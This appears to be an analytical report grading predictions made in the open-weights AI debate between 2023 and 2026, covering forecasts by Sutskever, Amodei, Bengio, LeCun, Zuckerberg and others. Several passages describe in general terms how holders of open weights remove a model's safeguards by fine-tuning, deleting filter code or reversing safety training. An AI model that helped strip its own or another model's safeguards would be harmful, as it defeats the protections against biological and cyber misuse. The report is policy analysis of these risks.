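# Predictions in the open-weights debate, 2023–2026: which came true, which failed and which remain untested

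## What open-weight models are and how the predictions are scored

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model is available only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host. Since 2023, researchers, companies and legislators have argued over whether developers should keep releasing the weights of their most capable models, and both sides have relied heavily on forecasts. Restriction advocates think some models should stay closed or be released only after testing, though few want a general ban. Openness advocates think developers should remain free to release weights, or that governments should encourage them to. Many of the two sides' predictions can now be checked.

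### Weights, and what it means to have them

A language model is a long calculation that turns text into numbers, combines them with a fixed set of other numbers, called weights, and produces a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to make these scores more accurate.

Training produces a file of the model's parameters. Kant and Warner (2026), who head the American startup Poolside, report in *Introducing Laguna XS.2 and Laguna M.1* that the larger of the two models has 225 billion parameters, which take up about 225 gigabytes at one byte each. Anyone who has that file and the comparatively short program that carries out the calculation has the model. The smaller Laguna fits on a single graphics processor, but the biggest open-weight models need server hardware, which most people would have to rent.

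When people download a model and run it themselves, its developer cannot see how they use it. A hospital can summarise medical notes without sending them to another company, but a fraudster can also use the model without a company noticing a pattern in their prompts and closing their account.

The holder can also change the model. Developers use fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on additional data, to adapt a model to uses such as a minority language or legal drafting. Others use it to remove safeguards, the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence guided by over 100 experts, describes several ways to do this. A user can train the model on harmful examples, delete the code that blocks harmful uses, or reverse the earlier safety training.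 Attackers may also search a downloaded model for weaknesses that work on similar closed models.

Nobody can take back a release of open weights. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model, which stops many casual users from getting it, but they cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded. The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, while an open-weight developer can only publish a new version, which users may not adopt.

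Restriction advocates usually cite that permanence as the main danger, but users have reason to like it, because no government can force the withdrawal of a model already stored on thousands of disks. In June 2026, a US export directive barred foreign nationals from two closed Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) recounts that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone in order to comply, and announced their return on 1 July.

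People often call open-weight models "open source", but most of them aren't. Under the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition*, open source weights must come with the code that produced them and information about the training data. Meta's Llama models don't qualify because they have restrictive licences and come without training code. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra comes much closer because NVIDIA published its training data and recipes too. The distinction hardly matters for misuse, since the weights alone are enough to run and fine-tune a model. It matters more for claims about research, because scientists often want the training data as well. Forecasters in this debate tend to write "open source" when they mean open weights, and whether their forecasts come true depends on the weights.

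### The terms of the argument

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with other tools, usually the internet alone. To measure it, researchers give one group a model and another group only a search engine, set both the same task and compare the results.

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what closed models, the internet and older tools already allow. It can be small even when uplift is large. Suppose a new open-weight model makes novices twice as good at some dangerous laboratory task as they are with a search engine. The marginal risk is close to zero if a closed model with weak safeguards already gave them the same help, but large if the closed model's safeguards hold. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is therefore about the baseline. Bengio and colleagues warn that when releases are judged by marginal risk, each can look acceptable compared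 with what came before it while the total risk rises.

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Open-weight developers can use it to catch up with a closed model without seeing its weights. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability level and an open-weight model matching it. Bengio and colleagues put it at less than a year in early 2026. The lag matters to both sides because it is the time defenders have to prepare for abilities that will soon be beyond anyone's control.

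A few events recur throughout this report. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone leaked them to the public. Meta released Llama 2 openly that July. In 2024 the two camps fought over a California safety bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. In July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked first on a major web programming leaderboard.

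### How the scoring works

Scoring a forecast fairly requires knowing who made it, when, in what words and with what deadline, and whether it concerned open weights or AI in general. The exact words matter because forecasts become less precise when people repeat them, usually in ways that favour the forecaster.

Deadlines matter because many forecasts turn out to be early rather than simply wrong. The annual State of AI Report, which Nathan Benaich writes with the investment firm Air Street Capital, ends with about ten forecasts for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China, and in 2019 it marked that forecast a miss. By 2022, as State of AI Report (2026) notes, chips were at the centre of American export controls. The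 report let the miss stand, on the ground that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". Many forecasts about open weights have no deadline, so they can never fail and remain untested unless they come true.

Each prediction receives one of five verdicts. The examples come from the scorecard in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), but the verdicts here sometimes differ from its grades.

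| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Borne out | The event happened as worded, in time | 2024: an open model would beat OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning benchmarks. DeepSeek R1 did |
| Partly borne out | The direction was right but a stated condition failed | 2023: an AI-focused company would make a major stock market listing. Cerebras had only filed for one |
| Not borne out | The deadline passed without the event | 2023: a group would spend over $1 billion training a single model within the year |
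| Untested | The date or the condition has not arrived | 2026: an AI-led cyberattack will steal a closed frontier model's complete weights |
| Unscorable | No observation could settle it as worded | 2018: deep learning would keep dominating "the discussion" |

Most conditional predictions, those of the form "if models reach capability X and are released openly, then Y", also count as untested. Until someone releases the weights of a model with capability X, a year without Y doesn't count for or against the prediction.

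A harm caused through a closed model does not confirm a forecast about open ones. Benaich describes a case from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report in which a group in northern Yemen used several instances of Claude, a closed model, as a software team to write guidance software for weapons. The group test-fired a rocket, and the test appears to have failed. This case supports a forecast that AI would help armed groups work on weapons, but not a forecast that open weights would do so. If anything, it slightly lowers the estimated marginal risk of open release, since it shows what people could already get from a closed service.

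The Yemen case became public because Anthropic could see how people were using its model. If the group had used a downloaded model, there might well be no report. A lack of documented harm through open weights is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same lack would be for closed models, which favours restriction advocates.

The scoring also allows for the possibility that a forecast failed because people heeded it and took precautions. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models before release, after their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If no such weapon appears, it could be because the warning was wrong or because the safeguards worked.

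A precaution can explain why a predicted harm did not happen only if it was on record before the deadline and could plausibly have prevented the harm. Without these conditions, any failed warning could be excused. The second condition is hard to meet for open-weight models. Training a model to refuse harmful requests cannot explain the absence of harm if users can reverse that training. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a better candidate. Bengio and colleagues cite research that found it ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training.

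*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027, states in advance what evidence would change each verdict. This practice is worth adopting because it makes a verdict much harder to defend out of stubbornness.

### A worked example

The State of AI Report is a good test case because it set a deadline for a forecast about open weights and graded it a year later. On 9 October 2025, *State of AI Report 2025* (Benaich, 2025) predicted that within twelve months a "major AI lab leans back into open-sourcing frontier models" in order "to win over the current US administration". In 2026 Benaich and his co-authors marked the prediction a hit. They cited the weights of two Poolside models, Laguna M.1 and Laguna S 2.1, along with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and a commitment to open weights from the startup Reflection AI. They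 added that major labs had backed advocacy for American open-weight models.

The State of AI Report's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* defined the strong version of its prediction as a major frontier lab releasing, or committing to release, a model at or near the frontier while explicitly tying the decision to American competitiveness, policy access or national strategy. It judged that OpenAI's gpt-oss models of August 2025 did not meet this definition because they came before the forecast and were a tier below the frontier.

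The releases they counted do not seem to fit the prediction much better. The word "major" is one difficulty, because Benaich himself calls the frontier of 2026 a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the list contains no release from any of them. About 60 research staff built Poolside's models, and Kant and Warner speak of making "progress towards the frontier", which suggests they have not reached it. NVIDIA is certainly a major company, but as a chipmaker.

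"Frontier" is almost as hard a standard to meet. NVIDIA (2026) calls Nemotron 3 Ultra "frontier-scale", a phrase that fits the model's size better than its ability. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that it was the highest-scoring American open-weight model on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but that its performance was "not in the top tier". *Neolab frontier model dates* (2026), from the forecasting company FutureSearch, offers a measurable definition, under which a lab has a frontier model once it appears in the top five of that index. Nemotron 3 Ultra would very probably not meet this definition.

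Poolside does not fit the word "back", because it had never released a model to the public before April 2026. Reflection was already presenting itself as America's open frontier lab when it raised $2 billion in October 2025, and the forecasters list that among the signs visible before they published. If gpt-oss came too early to count, that sign did too. Turing Post reports that Reflection announced its Beam model on 5 October 2026 and made the weights available on 16 October, a week after the forecast's twelve months ended.

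The motive has the best support, though even that is loose. The Next Web's *Poolside releases Laguna S 2.1, the open-weight coding model* describes a pitch to be the West's answer to the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. That competitive language is close to what the forecasters asked for, but it is not quite an attempt to win over an administration.

*2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* (2025), a review on the forum LessWrong, counted at most five labs as major, named only Elon Musk's xAI as a realistic candidate, and gave the forecast a 15% chance of coming true. The reviewer trusted the forecasters to grade themselves accurately and set up betting markets that would be settled by those grades. Anyone who bet based on the reviewer's strict reading would have lost.

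The graders also had an interest in the result. Air Street Capital's *2025 Year in Review* describes the firm as a first investor in Poolside, two of whose models count towards the hit. The investment may not have affected the grade, since the graders gave themselves only two hits out of ten that year and publish a reason for every grade so that others can dispute it. Under their rules, though, a forecast that gets the right trend "through the wrong actor" earns a partial.

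The prediction seems partly borne out. American companies released more capable open weights, and some of them described the releases in terms of national competition. It would have been fully borne out if OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had released a near-frontier open-weight model before 9 October 2026 and described it in the same terms. A reader who requires a top-five model from a top-five lab would grade it not borne out.

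## What advocates of restriction predicted

Restriction advocates made many of their best-known forecasts between March and October 2023, after the LLaMA leak, and most of those forecasts rest on the same argument.

### The argument

Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that no method could reliably prevent this. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues estimated in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023) that renting the computing power to train Meta's largest Llama 2 model would have cost an individual $3–6 million. Fine-tuning a version with its refusals removed cost $200. Fine-tuning can also add abilities, so a company's tests before release do not establish what its model will be able to do afterwards.

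Monitoring open-weight models fails for similar reasons. Anthropic runs a separate filter that blocks answers about biological weapons. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a forum post from February 2026, points out that people who run a model on their own hardware can switch off such a filter. A company can also refuse to serve someone it distrusts, but anyone can download open weights anonymously.

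Seger and colleagues wrote that there is no "undo" function for releasing a model's weights. They added that the people who want to exploit a flaw have the most reason not to install a corrected version.

A company that wrongly withholds a safe model can release it a year later, with a year's benefits lost, but it can do very little after wrongly releasing a dangerous one. That is a reason to wait even when the danger is unlikely, provided it would be severe enough. Seger and colleagues wanted to keep some models closed "at least initially" rather than permanently, because they thought society might become more resilient and safety methods might improve in the meantime. The argument for waiting is weaker when another developer is about to release an equally capable model, because waiting then prevents very little.

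The last step in the argument is the lag between closed models and comparable open ones, which the February 2026 post puts at 6 to 12 months. If the lag stays that short, a company that keeps dangerous users away from its closed model delays their access to similar capabilities by a year at most.

Defenders get access to an open model too, and Seger and colleagues accepted that for ordinary software, openness helps defenders more than attackers. They expected the balance to shift towards attackers as models became more capable, because flaws in a model take a lot of work to find, are often difficult to fix, and remain in products that other people have built from it.

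Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, has a different reply, which the post quotes. He expects closed models to be so far ahead by the time it matters that governments using them would probably discover any terrorist group working with an open one. The post's author answers that this would require surveillance of AI users worldwide, which almost nobody is proposing, and that early signs of biological risk have arrived well before any such protection. That seems right for the near future. The author still does not support regulating open models today, and wrote the post partly in the hope that someone would find an alternative.

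Few people dispute that users can remove a model's safeguards or that released weights cannot be recalled. Most of the forecasts concern a more uncertain question, whether a model will become dangerous enough, before defences exist, for this to matter much.

### The forecasts of 2023

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made one of the earliest predictions. On 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI announced GPT-4 while disclosing almost nothing about how it had built the model, he told the journalist James Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, that he expected it to be "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is just not wise" in a few years. He reasoned that models would at some point make it easy to cause a great deal of harm.

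Sutskever predicted that everyone would come to see open release as unwise, though he was defending secrecy about data and methods as well as weights. That has not happened. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and Sutskever's former colleague, said in early 2025 that the company had been on the wrong side of history about openness. OpenAI released open weights that August. Sutskever may still turn out to be right about the harm, but it was very unlikely that everyone would come to agree with him.

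The next forecast concerned ordinary crime. On 6 June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the LLaMA leak, warning of the model's potential misuse in "spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations, harassment, and other wrongdoing and harms" (U.S. Senate, 2023). They cited the image generator Stable Diffusion, which people had already used to make pornographic deepfakes, and a test in which LLaMA wrote a note posing as someone's son and asking for money, a request that ChatGPT refused.

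The letter is about open weights, but it sets no deadline and predicts only a "potential", so its prediction could hardly fail. The senators' more useful claim was that closed models could adapt to abuse while a leaked one would "always be available to bad actors", though they acknowledged that criminals had misused ChatGPT too. They also conceded that openness could help people find and fix flaws and keep a few companies from dominating the field.

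Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the most precise forecast in testimony to a subcommittee chaired by Blumenthal on 25 July 2023. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply the steps of a biological attack that people cannot learn from Google or textbooks. It found that systems at the time could supply some of these steps, incompletely and unreliably. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, Amodei (2023) extrapolated to the systems he expected in two to three years and saw "a substantial risk" that they could supply all the missing steps unless "appropriate guardrails and mitigations" were in place by then.

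Amodei was forecasting what models would be able to do, not an attack, and he attached a condition. Both qualifications soon disappeared. According to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal opened the hearing by saying that several witnesses expected some of the worst biological dangers in two years. Amodei then left the condition out of his spoken statement. Near the end he named the years, "2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024", and added that things would go badly if nothing restrained what people could do with AI.

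Amodei's forecast of two to three years applied to AI in general, and specifically to the most advanced models. Open models appear in one sentence of his written testimony, as one of several ways a bad actor might get around a careful company. When Blumenthal raised them directly, Amodei said the risks from those released so far were "relatively limited" and he wasn't sure he objected to them, but he thought their growth was heading somewhere very dangerous, though he gave no date. If open-weight models trail the most advanced models by under a year, his forecast would imply open-weight models with the same abilities by mid-2027 at the latest, but he did not draw that inference. People who praise or mock his testimony as a prediction about open weights are therefore mostly citing something he didn't say.

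Yoshua Bengio, the University of Montreal computer scientist who later led the International AI Safety Report, testified beside him. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) is also mainly about AI in general. Bengio thought human-level AI could arrive within a few years to a couple of decades, and he feared losing control of it. He proposed that only licence holders should have access to trained models beyond "a critical threshold of competency", and that a substantial fraction of those holders should have to spread the benefits so that a few corporations did not end up with all the power.

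In the hearing he went further, saying that someone could cheaply tune a public model to behave like an internet troll and that one immediate fix was to "avoid releasing more of these pretrained large models". Taken literally, this would halt open releases of large models, the closest any of these forecasters came to proposing a general ban.

Bengio also quoted his colleague Geoffrey Hinton: "If nuclear bombs were software, would you allow open source of nuclear bombs?" This comparison is about open release but predicts nothing, so it can't be scored. It also assumes the point in dispute, which is whether and when some model will be dangerous enough to deserve the comparison. Unlike a bomb, which has one use, model weights are used mostly for ordinary work. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and the third witness, offered a better comparison. He said that if a company sold enriched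 uranium in supermarkets and somebody built a bomb with it, a warning on the packet would not absolve the company.

Two research papers specifically about open weights followed in the autumn. Seger and colleagues, most of them at universities and policy institutes, submitted theirs on 29 September 2023. They thought the models of the time had arguably not reached the threshold for the most extreme risks. Their abstract states that open release of some models likely to arrive in the near future "may" carry risks that outweigh its benefits, a claim that is almost impossible to refute. Their recommendations go further, advising recognition that some models "will be too risky to open-source, at least initially". That is a forecast, but it gives no year or measurable level of ability.

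Gopal and colleagues, a group around the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published the most categorical forecast in October. They asked 17 people to pose as bioterrorists who did not hide their aims and to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus, using two versions of Llama 2. One still had its safeguards, to simulate a future model with near-perfect refusals. Developers had tuned the other to answer anything. The researchers concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models, however well protected, "will trigger the proliferation of capabilities sufficient to acquire pandemic agents". They wrote that current models had arguably not crossed the threshold at which open release does more harm than good, but that future models would.

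The experiment involved 17 people and one model, which is too little to establish the forecast about future models. That forecast extrapolates from past progress and might still be correct. Every participant had both models and the web, so without a group limited to a search engine, the researchers could not measure uplift, the help the models gave beyond what a web search provides.

They proposed a remedy narrower than a ban, based on the liability of nuclear plant owners. Developers who released weights, or failed to keep them secure, would be liable for any catastrophe above a set size, whoever caused it, and would have to insure against it. Insurers would have a reason to test models, and a model with no dangerous biological ability would cost little to insure.

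Only the forecasts by Sutskever and Amodei came with a time limit that has now more or less run out.

| Forecast | Date | About | Deadline | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever, to Vincent | 15 March 2023 | Open release | "A few years" | Experts still disagreeing |
| U.S. Senate letter | 6 June 2023 | Open weights | None | Closed models proving no easier to police |
| Amodei | 25 July 2023 | AI in general | 2025–2026 | Unprotected models still unable to supply the missing steps |
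| Bengio | 25 July 2023 | Mostly AI in general | A few years to two decades | No human-level AI by the mid-2040s |
| Hinton, quoted by Bengio | 25 July 2023 | Open release | None | Nothing |
| Seger and colleagues | 29 September 2023 | Open weights | "Near future" | Unclear without a stated threshold |
| Gopal and colleagues | October 2023 | Open weights | None | A far more capable open model that does not spread the ability |

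### Anthropic's position in July 2026

Amodei returned to the subject three years later, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 had alarmed Silicon Valley. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the Trump administration was considering action, including sanctions on Chinese labs it accused of distilling American models. Dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter against restrictions on open weights, but Anthropic did not.

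In a statement published by Anthropic on 27 July 2026, Amodei wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States, a risk he thought was the same whether or not anyone published the weights. His second was misuse in cyber or biological attacks, along with models that have serious alignment problems. He thought open weights were potentially riskier here, but argued that banning American businesses from using them would achieve nothing because those businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

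He instead asked the United States to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, act against smuggling, and crack down on industrial-scale distillation. He also called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release, with weaker models exempt.

The testing proposal treats open and closed models alike in principle, but the tests would probably be harder for open models to pass. A company can show that its closed model is safe with its filters switched on. Seger and colleagues had already recommended that testers of an open model consider how people might fine-tune it for misuse, which means assuming that its safeguards will be removed. A closed model could therefore pass a test that an equally capable open model fails. Amodei wrote that testing should settle whether open models are riskier. He also conceded that testing would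 have to be global to work, with China taking part, and hoped that a shared interest in preventing biological weapons would make that possible. Without global testing, a developer outside the system could release the weights anyway.

He disputed the signatories' claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon while a vaccine takes years. The statement contains no new date. In 2023 he had challenged openness advocates to find guardrails that people could not easily remove, and by 2026 Anthropic was itself researching the problem with the company AE Studio.

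### The charge of commercial interest

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so restrictions on open ones could bring it customers. Axios reports that David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, and others accused the company of using safety to protect its business. *The real AI doomsday scenario*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, called Amodei's conclusions cynical and noted that Anthropic was seeking a stock market valuation near $1 trillion. Amodei replied that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal".

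The suspicion of a commercial motive is reasonable. Sutskever told Vincent in 2023 that competition was a more pressing reason for OpenAI's secrecy than safety. Amodei's rejection of a ban counts in his favour, since a ban would have helped Anthropic most directly, but limits on chips and distillation would also slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. However, Google and OpenAI sell closed models too, and they signed the letter. A commercial motive doesn't make a forecast false. Bengio and Gopal's group were not selling a closed model, and their 2023 statements about open weights were more sweeping than anything in Amodei's testimony.

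## What advocates of openness predicted

Advocates of openness mostly forecast that open models would overtake closed ones and that restrictions would leave a few companies in control of AI. They made far fewer forecasts about harm. On safety, they mostly compare open release with a world of closed models, which they think is dangerous too.

### The case for open weights

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-developed an early method of fine-tuning language models, published one of the fullest arguments for openness, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, on 10 July 2023. It began as a review of a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most capable models.

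Howard argued that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee it will never do harm. A regulator who wants to rule out misuse therefore has to keep the model behind a narrow service such as ChatGPT. The people who run the service can still fine-tune the full model, study it and use it to build a better one, but their customers can't. If AI becomes very powerful, everyone who wants power will try to get a full model. Many will succeed, because weights are easy to copy and any large company could afford the roughly $100 million that it then cost to train a leading model. Howard thought restriction would mostly shut out people who have neither that kind of money nor a willingness to steal, and that the groups left with the technology "could become more powerful than any state".

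He also expected limits on training to fail, because volunteers could link their gaming computers over the internet and train a model together, and enforcing a limit would then mean watching everyone's computer. He cited one decentralised cloud service and some recent research. These suggested that pooled training was possible, but not that volunteers could keep up with a company's data centre.

Howard wanted governments to regulate harmful uses instead, and to protect the places an attacker would need, such as chemical laboratories. He would otherwise give everyone the full models, since most people are not criminals and many would use them for defence. He pointed to software, where most websites run on open source programs and security experts distrust protection that relies on secrecy.

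The software comparison is only partly right. A programmer can often find a bug by reading the code, but reading a model's billions of weights reveals almost nothing, so its flaws have to be found by experiment. Open weights help with that. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that several kinds of safety research need the weights, that a closed developer's filters can make some experiments impossible, and that closed developers regularly retire models, which stops anyone from repeating earlier work.

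Howard considered two futures. In the first, AI stops improving before it can threaten society, and regulating models is unnecessary but does little damage. In the second, AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, and regulation puts it in the hands of an elite. Restriction advocates such as Gopal and Seger worried about an intermediate case, in which a model could help a few people start a pandemic but couldn't make its owner stronger than a state. Keeping the weights closed might then prevent a disaster with only modest political harm. Howard proposed using AI to help secure laboratories and the machines that print DNA. He admitted that this would be a big job, and the work would have to be finished before such models arrived.

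Howard thought there was time, citing an estimate by Ted Sanders of OpenAI and Ari Allyn-Feuer of the drugmaker GSK that transformative artificial general intelligence had a less than 1% chance of arriving by 2043. The estimate can't be confirmed before 2043, but if the technology arrives sooner, the estimate will have failed, along with much of Howard's argument against hurrying. His forecasts about how particular laws would affect open models belong with the other predictions about regulation.

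In October 2023 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published a shorter version of the safety case, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. Its 1,821 signatories included the security expert Bruce Schneier, the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. They accepted that malicious people could abuse open models, but said the same was true of proprietary technology and that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous".

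The signatories named no model, date or measurable result, perhaps because they disagreed about how developers should release open models. The claim therefore cannot be scored as worded. A scorable version would need something to count, such as safety methods that researchers developed on open weights and closed companies then adopted.

### Forecasts that open models would win

On 4 May 2023 the newsletter SemiAnalysis published a leaked Google memo under the title *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023). According to Fortune (2023), Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, wrote the memo, which had circulated inside the company since early April.

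Sernau had spent a month watching hobbyists improve Meta's leaked LLaMA model. They used low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that stores the changes to a model in a set of numbers up to several thousand times smaller than the model's full set of weights. One person could adapt a model this way in an evening on a good laptop, often for about $100. People could also stack these changes to keep improving an old model without retraining it. Sernau concluded that quick work on small models would beat slow work on giant ones. His examples included Vicuna, which cost $300 to train and seemed to match Google's Bard chatbot, though he called the test used to compare them "suspect".

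In the leaked 2023 memo "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI", the Google engineer Luke Sernau forecast that open models "can and will eventually eclipse" OpenAI's unless the company changed its stance on openness. He also wrote that people would not pay for a restricted model if a free, unrestricted one was about as good. Both forecasts are conditional, and the first has no deadline. Dylan Patel and Afzal Ahmad, who published the memo, disagreed with it, as did the other researchers they asked.

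Sernau's reasoning is weak because the cheap models started from expensive ones. Meta had paid to train LLaMA, and Vicuna's developers had trained it partly on people's conversations with ChatGPT. Sernau thought hobbyists no longer depended on LLaMA once the chip company Cerebras had released its own models, but those also came from a company. To keep up, hobbyists would need some company to give away each new generation of models.

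LeCun was blunter, writing on 14 October 2023, "Open source AI models will soon become unbeatable. Period." He gave no deadline, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the danger of AI, set one in a betting question on Manifold, *Is LeCun right that open-source AI will soon become 'unbeatable'?* It would resolve "yes" if, at the end of 2025, open models clearly dominated the leaderboards or received most of what businesses spent on running models. It resolved "no" on 1 January 2026.

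Some traders thought the test was unfair. One argued that an open Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, already matched the best closed models at about a quarter of the cost. Another argued that the question would resolve "no" even if LeCun was right in spirit. Yudkowsky was not a neutral judge either. But similar quality for less money makes a model a strong competitor, and "unbeatable" is a much bigger claim. LeCun's forecast had not come true by the end of 2025, so it was wrong unless "soon" means more than two years.

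LeCun held to his prediction after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. He wrote that the right lesson was that "Open source models are surpassing proprietary ones", as ITPro's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek has Silicon Valley flustered* recounts, though R1 had only roughly matched OpenAI's o1. The slogan "open-source will win" may not be his. It is the headline of Dixit's 2024 report on a talk in Delhi, in which LeCun said only that open source software platforms were more powerful and more secure than closed ones.

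By 2026 LeCun had left Meta and was promoting Project Tapestry, in which countries would train a shared model without handing over their data. In a keynote at the United Nations that Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he predicted that open platforms would "inevitably" displace proprietary AI, just as Linux on ordinary hardware had displaced the systems of companies like Sun Microsystems in the early 2000s. He had become more cautious about quality. He said the language models that individual countries build were "good, they're not great", and that a worldwide effort "could actually surpass" the proprietary ones.

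The comparison with Linux leaves out the cost of computing. A volunteer can contribute code to Linux from a laptop, but training a leading model takes many processors. Kapoor and colleagues list the cost of training as a barrier to new developers and think open models are unlikely to reduce concentration among the companies that supply chips and computing power. They add that open developers lack the user feedback that closed companies use to improve their models.

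Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the easiest of these forecasts to check. In "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", published on 23 July 2024 with the release of Llama 3.1, he wrote that he expected Llama models to become "the most advanced in the industry" starting in 2025. That forecast failed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Meta struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Zuckerberg also expected most developers to begin using mainly open models, and he doubted that closing models would keep them from China, because spies could steal the weights.

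In August 2026 he published another essay in favour of openness, warning that concentrated control of superintelligence would be worse for everyone else. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, at about the same time.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Deadline | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sernau | April 2023, leaked in May | Open models will eclipse OpenAI's | "Eventually" | Nothing |
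| Howard | 10 July 2023 | Restricting models will concentrate power | None | Years of strict limits without such concentration |
| LeCun | 14 October 2023 | Open models will be unbeatable | "Soon" | Closed models still ahead after a few years |
| Mozilla's signatories | October 2023 | Openness makes AI safer | None | Nothing, as worded |
| Zuckerberg | 23 July 2024 | Llama will be the most advanced model | From 2025 | Other companies' models ahead throughout 2025 |
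| LeCun | 2026 | Open platforms will displace proprietary AI | None | Nothing |

### Kapoor and colleagues on marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues did not forecast who would win. Their paper of 27 February 2024 has 25 authors, most of them at universities and a few at organisations with a stake in openness, such as Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla. They asked whether anyone had shown that open models add to the risk of misuse, and they set out six steps that a study would have to complete to show it. Scam emails are a simple example:

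1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. A lone fraudster works differently from a government.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Fraudsters already send scam emails.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk. If filters catch scam emails no matter who or what wrote them, open models may add little.
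5. Work out how easily people could defend against the added risk, perhaps with the help of AI.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

They applied these steps to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They judged that neither the paper by Seger's group nor the one by Gopal's, both among the six, gave evidence of marginal risk. They wrote that an incomplete study was not necessarily flawed, but that it could not by itself demonstrate that open models had made society less safe.

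Kapoor and colleagues then assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because defenders can run the same searches and have better access to their own systems. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, many such models run on a laptop or phone, and no developer can block the request.

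The paper therefore criticised the evidence available at the time, and it is a mistake to cite it as a forecast that open models would be safe. It anticipated that the risk would change as models and defences improved. Its low estimate for software flaws assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the latest tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically. It also acknowledged that its framework does not weigh risks against benefits or cover unforeseen dangers.

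Restriction advocates can accept all of this and keep their forecasts, which were mainly about future models. The two sides disagree mainly about what to do when evidence is missing. Openness advocates think whoever wants a restriction should first show the harm, while restriction advocates reply that by the time anyone can show it, the weights will be public and impossible to recall. Before each release, developers could reduce this problem by working through the six steps on a version of the model with its safeguards removed.

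### The letter of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, a week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter to American policymakers. It is the most widely supported case for openness, but it contains hardly any forecasts.

The signatories wrote that open weights let organisations use a cheap model for routine work and pay for the best ones only when they need them. They said open weights also create competition among model developers, cloud providers and chipmakers, and save customers from depending on one supplier. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of released weights and modified versions are hard to trace, but opposed a ban because organisations facing attackers with advanced AI need comparable models to defend themselves. They argued that attackers can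 breach or misuse closed models too, and that relying on a handful of them creates "single points of failure". They also warned that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas".

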